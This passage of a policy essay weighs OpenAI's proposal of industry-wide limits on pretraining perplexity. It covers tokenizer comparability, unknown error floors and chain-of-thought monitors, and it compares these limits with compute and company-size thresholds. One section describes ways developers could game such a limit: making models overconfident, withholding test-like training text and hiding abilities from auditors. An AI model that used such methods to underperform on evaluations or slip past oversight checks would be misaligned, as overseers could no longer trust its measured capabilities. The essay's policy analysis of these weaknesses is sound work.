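| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

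A limit based on these scores would automatically account for one cause of ageing, more efficient pretraining. If a developer found a way to pretrain a model with a third of the compute, it would reach the limit with a third of the compute, and nobody would have to revise the number. A developer can also measure the score during training and stop before exceeding the limit, which isn't possible with most tests of dangerous capabilities.

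Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would voluntarily promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. Someone would still have to judge whether the new monitor was good enough, so lifting the numerical limit would depend on a standard.

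Pachocki also didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). He expects important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he didn't propose that range as the limit. A limit at 0.75 would affect OpenAI very differently from one at 0.65, so it's too early to tell whether the company has offered to give anything up.

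#### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. A score doesn't correspond to any particular task. It also leaves out progress after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

The most serious of these problems for a limit is that perplexity leaves out later training. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the progress came from reasoning and other improvements after pretraining. If the industry had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built a model about as capable as GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would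 therefore need tightening as later training improved, though perhaps less often than a compute limit.

Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero error. The floor is unknown, which makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement a given drop in error is. If the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. If the floor is 0.30, the same two drops would remove about 12 and 17 per cent. A regulator who wanted to raise the permitted level of ability in equal steps wouldn't know how far apart to put the limits.

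OpenAI also found the link between scores and abilities only afterwards, and Pachocki says it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. When he predicts that more will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, he is extrapolating from a short series of models from one company. Thezvi accepts that scores and abilities have moved together but doubts how much one caused the other, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the recent steep fall in the graph may come from the way OpenAI measured it.

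A better score doesn't even guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the measure sometimes favours the less accurate of two models, because it also depends on how confident they are. Suppose each token in a text has only two possibilities. Model A picks the correct one 80 per cent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80 per cent. Model B is right 85 per cent of the time but always gives its choice 99 per cent. Their scores are

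A: −0.80 × ln 0.80 − 0.20 × ln 0.20 ≈ 0.50

B: −0.85 × ln 0.99 − 0.15 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.70

Model B is right more often but gets a much worse score, because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A limit of 0.60 would forbid Model A and allow Model B. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes a similar warning about accuracy to Google DeepMind researchers.

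#### One text and two token counts

The comparison problem starts with how companies divide up text. A tokeniser is the software that splits text into tokens, and different companies' tokenisers split the same passage into different numbers of them. Suppose two models read the same passage and make the same total error of 1,000 nats, the unit of error when the logarithms are natural ones. The first company's tokeniser divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second company's divides it into 1,600:

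1,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 0.77

1,000 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 0.63

A limit of 0.70 would allow the first model and forbid the second, though they predicted the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that this would affect Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A naive limit on the score per token would therefore restrict OpenAI's main rival first. OpenAI employees replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard.

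They are right about the adjustment. If the passage takes up 5,000 bytes, both models made an error of about 0.29 bits per byte, whatever the number of tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, has suggested reporting scores this way. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could compare the two models directly only because it used OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test text.

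Choosing the text fairly is harder. A model trained mainly on code will predict OpenAI's code better than one trained mainly on novels, even if the second model is more capable in other ways. Pachocki warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. A shared test would need a mixture of texts, and the companies would have to agree on the proportions knowing that these would affect how soon each company reached the limit.

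#### Gaming the score

Companies normally want a low perplexity, but a limit on it would also give a company that wanted to keep training a reason to make its model score worse than it should. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company that could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

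Auditors would notice that trick immediately, but a developer could use subtler ones. It could make a model overconfident, like model B above, without changing which answer the model prefers. An auditor could undo this by adjusting the model's confidence before the test. A developer could also leave out training text that resembles the test and teach the model that material later. To detect this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might have to train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

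Sometimes nobody would be sure whether a company was cheating. Larsen and colleagues consider a developer that trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or switches to an unusual tokeniser. Either change might worsen the score but have a good technical reason. The auditor would have to judge the developer's intent, as they would under a principle.

They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise such as "we'll write a viable safety case". This seems right if an independent body holds the test text and can examine the model. Two auditors who run the same test should get the same score, while two readers of the same safety case may disagree about whether it is convincing. Much of that advantage disappears if the company chooses the text and runs the test itself.

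Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit but prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They think existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that does research better than people. Such an AI could then help build more capable systems without breaking the limit. They also worry about an overhang, because companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods and use them all at once when the limit ended. Pachocki concedes their main point about progress outside pretraining.

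Perplexity is harder to check than compute because someone has to run the model to measure it, whereas a cloud company can estimate from a customer's bill how many operations the customer ran. A company might let a trusted auditor do this test, but a government would be much less willing to let a rival state test its most advanced model. A perplexity limit is therefore easier to imagine among American companies than in a treaty with China. It also would not help inspectors find an undeclared model.

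### Should the law look at the company instead?

American laws and bills add tests of revenue and spending to their compute numbers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further by regulating large developers as organisations, partly because a single training run is a less useful guide to a product that combines many models. Rules for organisations can also cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how well a developer protects its secrets and how its staff use unreleased systems.

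Ball's earlier essay gives another reason to prefer company size to compute as a threshold. Developers want to use less compute, but most companies want to grow. Size thresholds, such as the stricter rules American banking law applies to banks with more capital, create some bad incentives near the line. But while companies might well redesign a training run to avoid writing a safety plan, few would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue to do so.

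A money test is also less affected by some technical changes. A developer that moves half its compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning or inference still has the same research budget, and an accountant can check that budget without deciding which operations belong to which model. The accountant still has to decide what counts as AI research. A company with many subsidiaries could also try to divide its spending among them, so the law has to combine affiliates' spending, as California's already does with revenue.

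Transformer's defence of compute thresholds argues that measures such as money spent and number of users are even weaker indicators of a model's capability than compute. It adds that many of them are available only after a company has released its product, which may be too late. This objection about timing is strong against revenue and user numbers but weaker against research spending, which a company can report while it is still developing a model. The objection about capability is harder to answer, and the California Report raises a similar doubt about company size.

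A threshold based on research spending would also go out of date as methods improve. Suppose it takes $1 billion to develop a dangerous capability today, and a law covers companies that spend at least that much on research. If the cost falls as fast as the compute needed, after two years it will be about $111 million if methods improve threefold a year, or $28 million if they improve sixfold. The real cost probably falls more slowly, because researchers' salaries and the cost of failed experiments don't shrink at the same rate. But a company could still develop the capability while spending far less than the threshold, so legislators would have to lower it, as they would a compute number.
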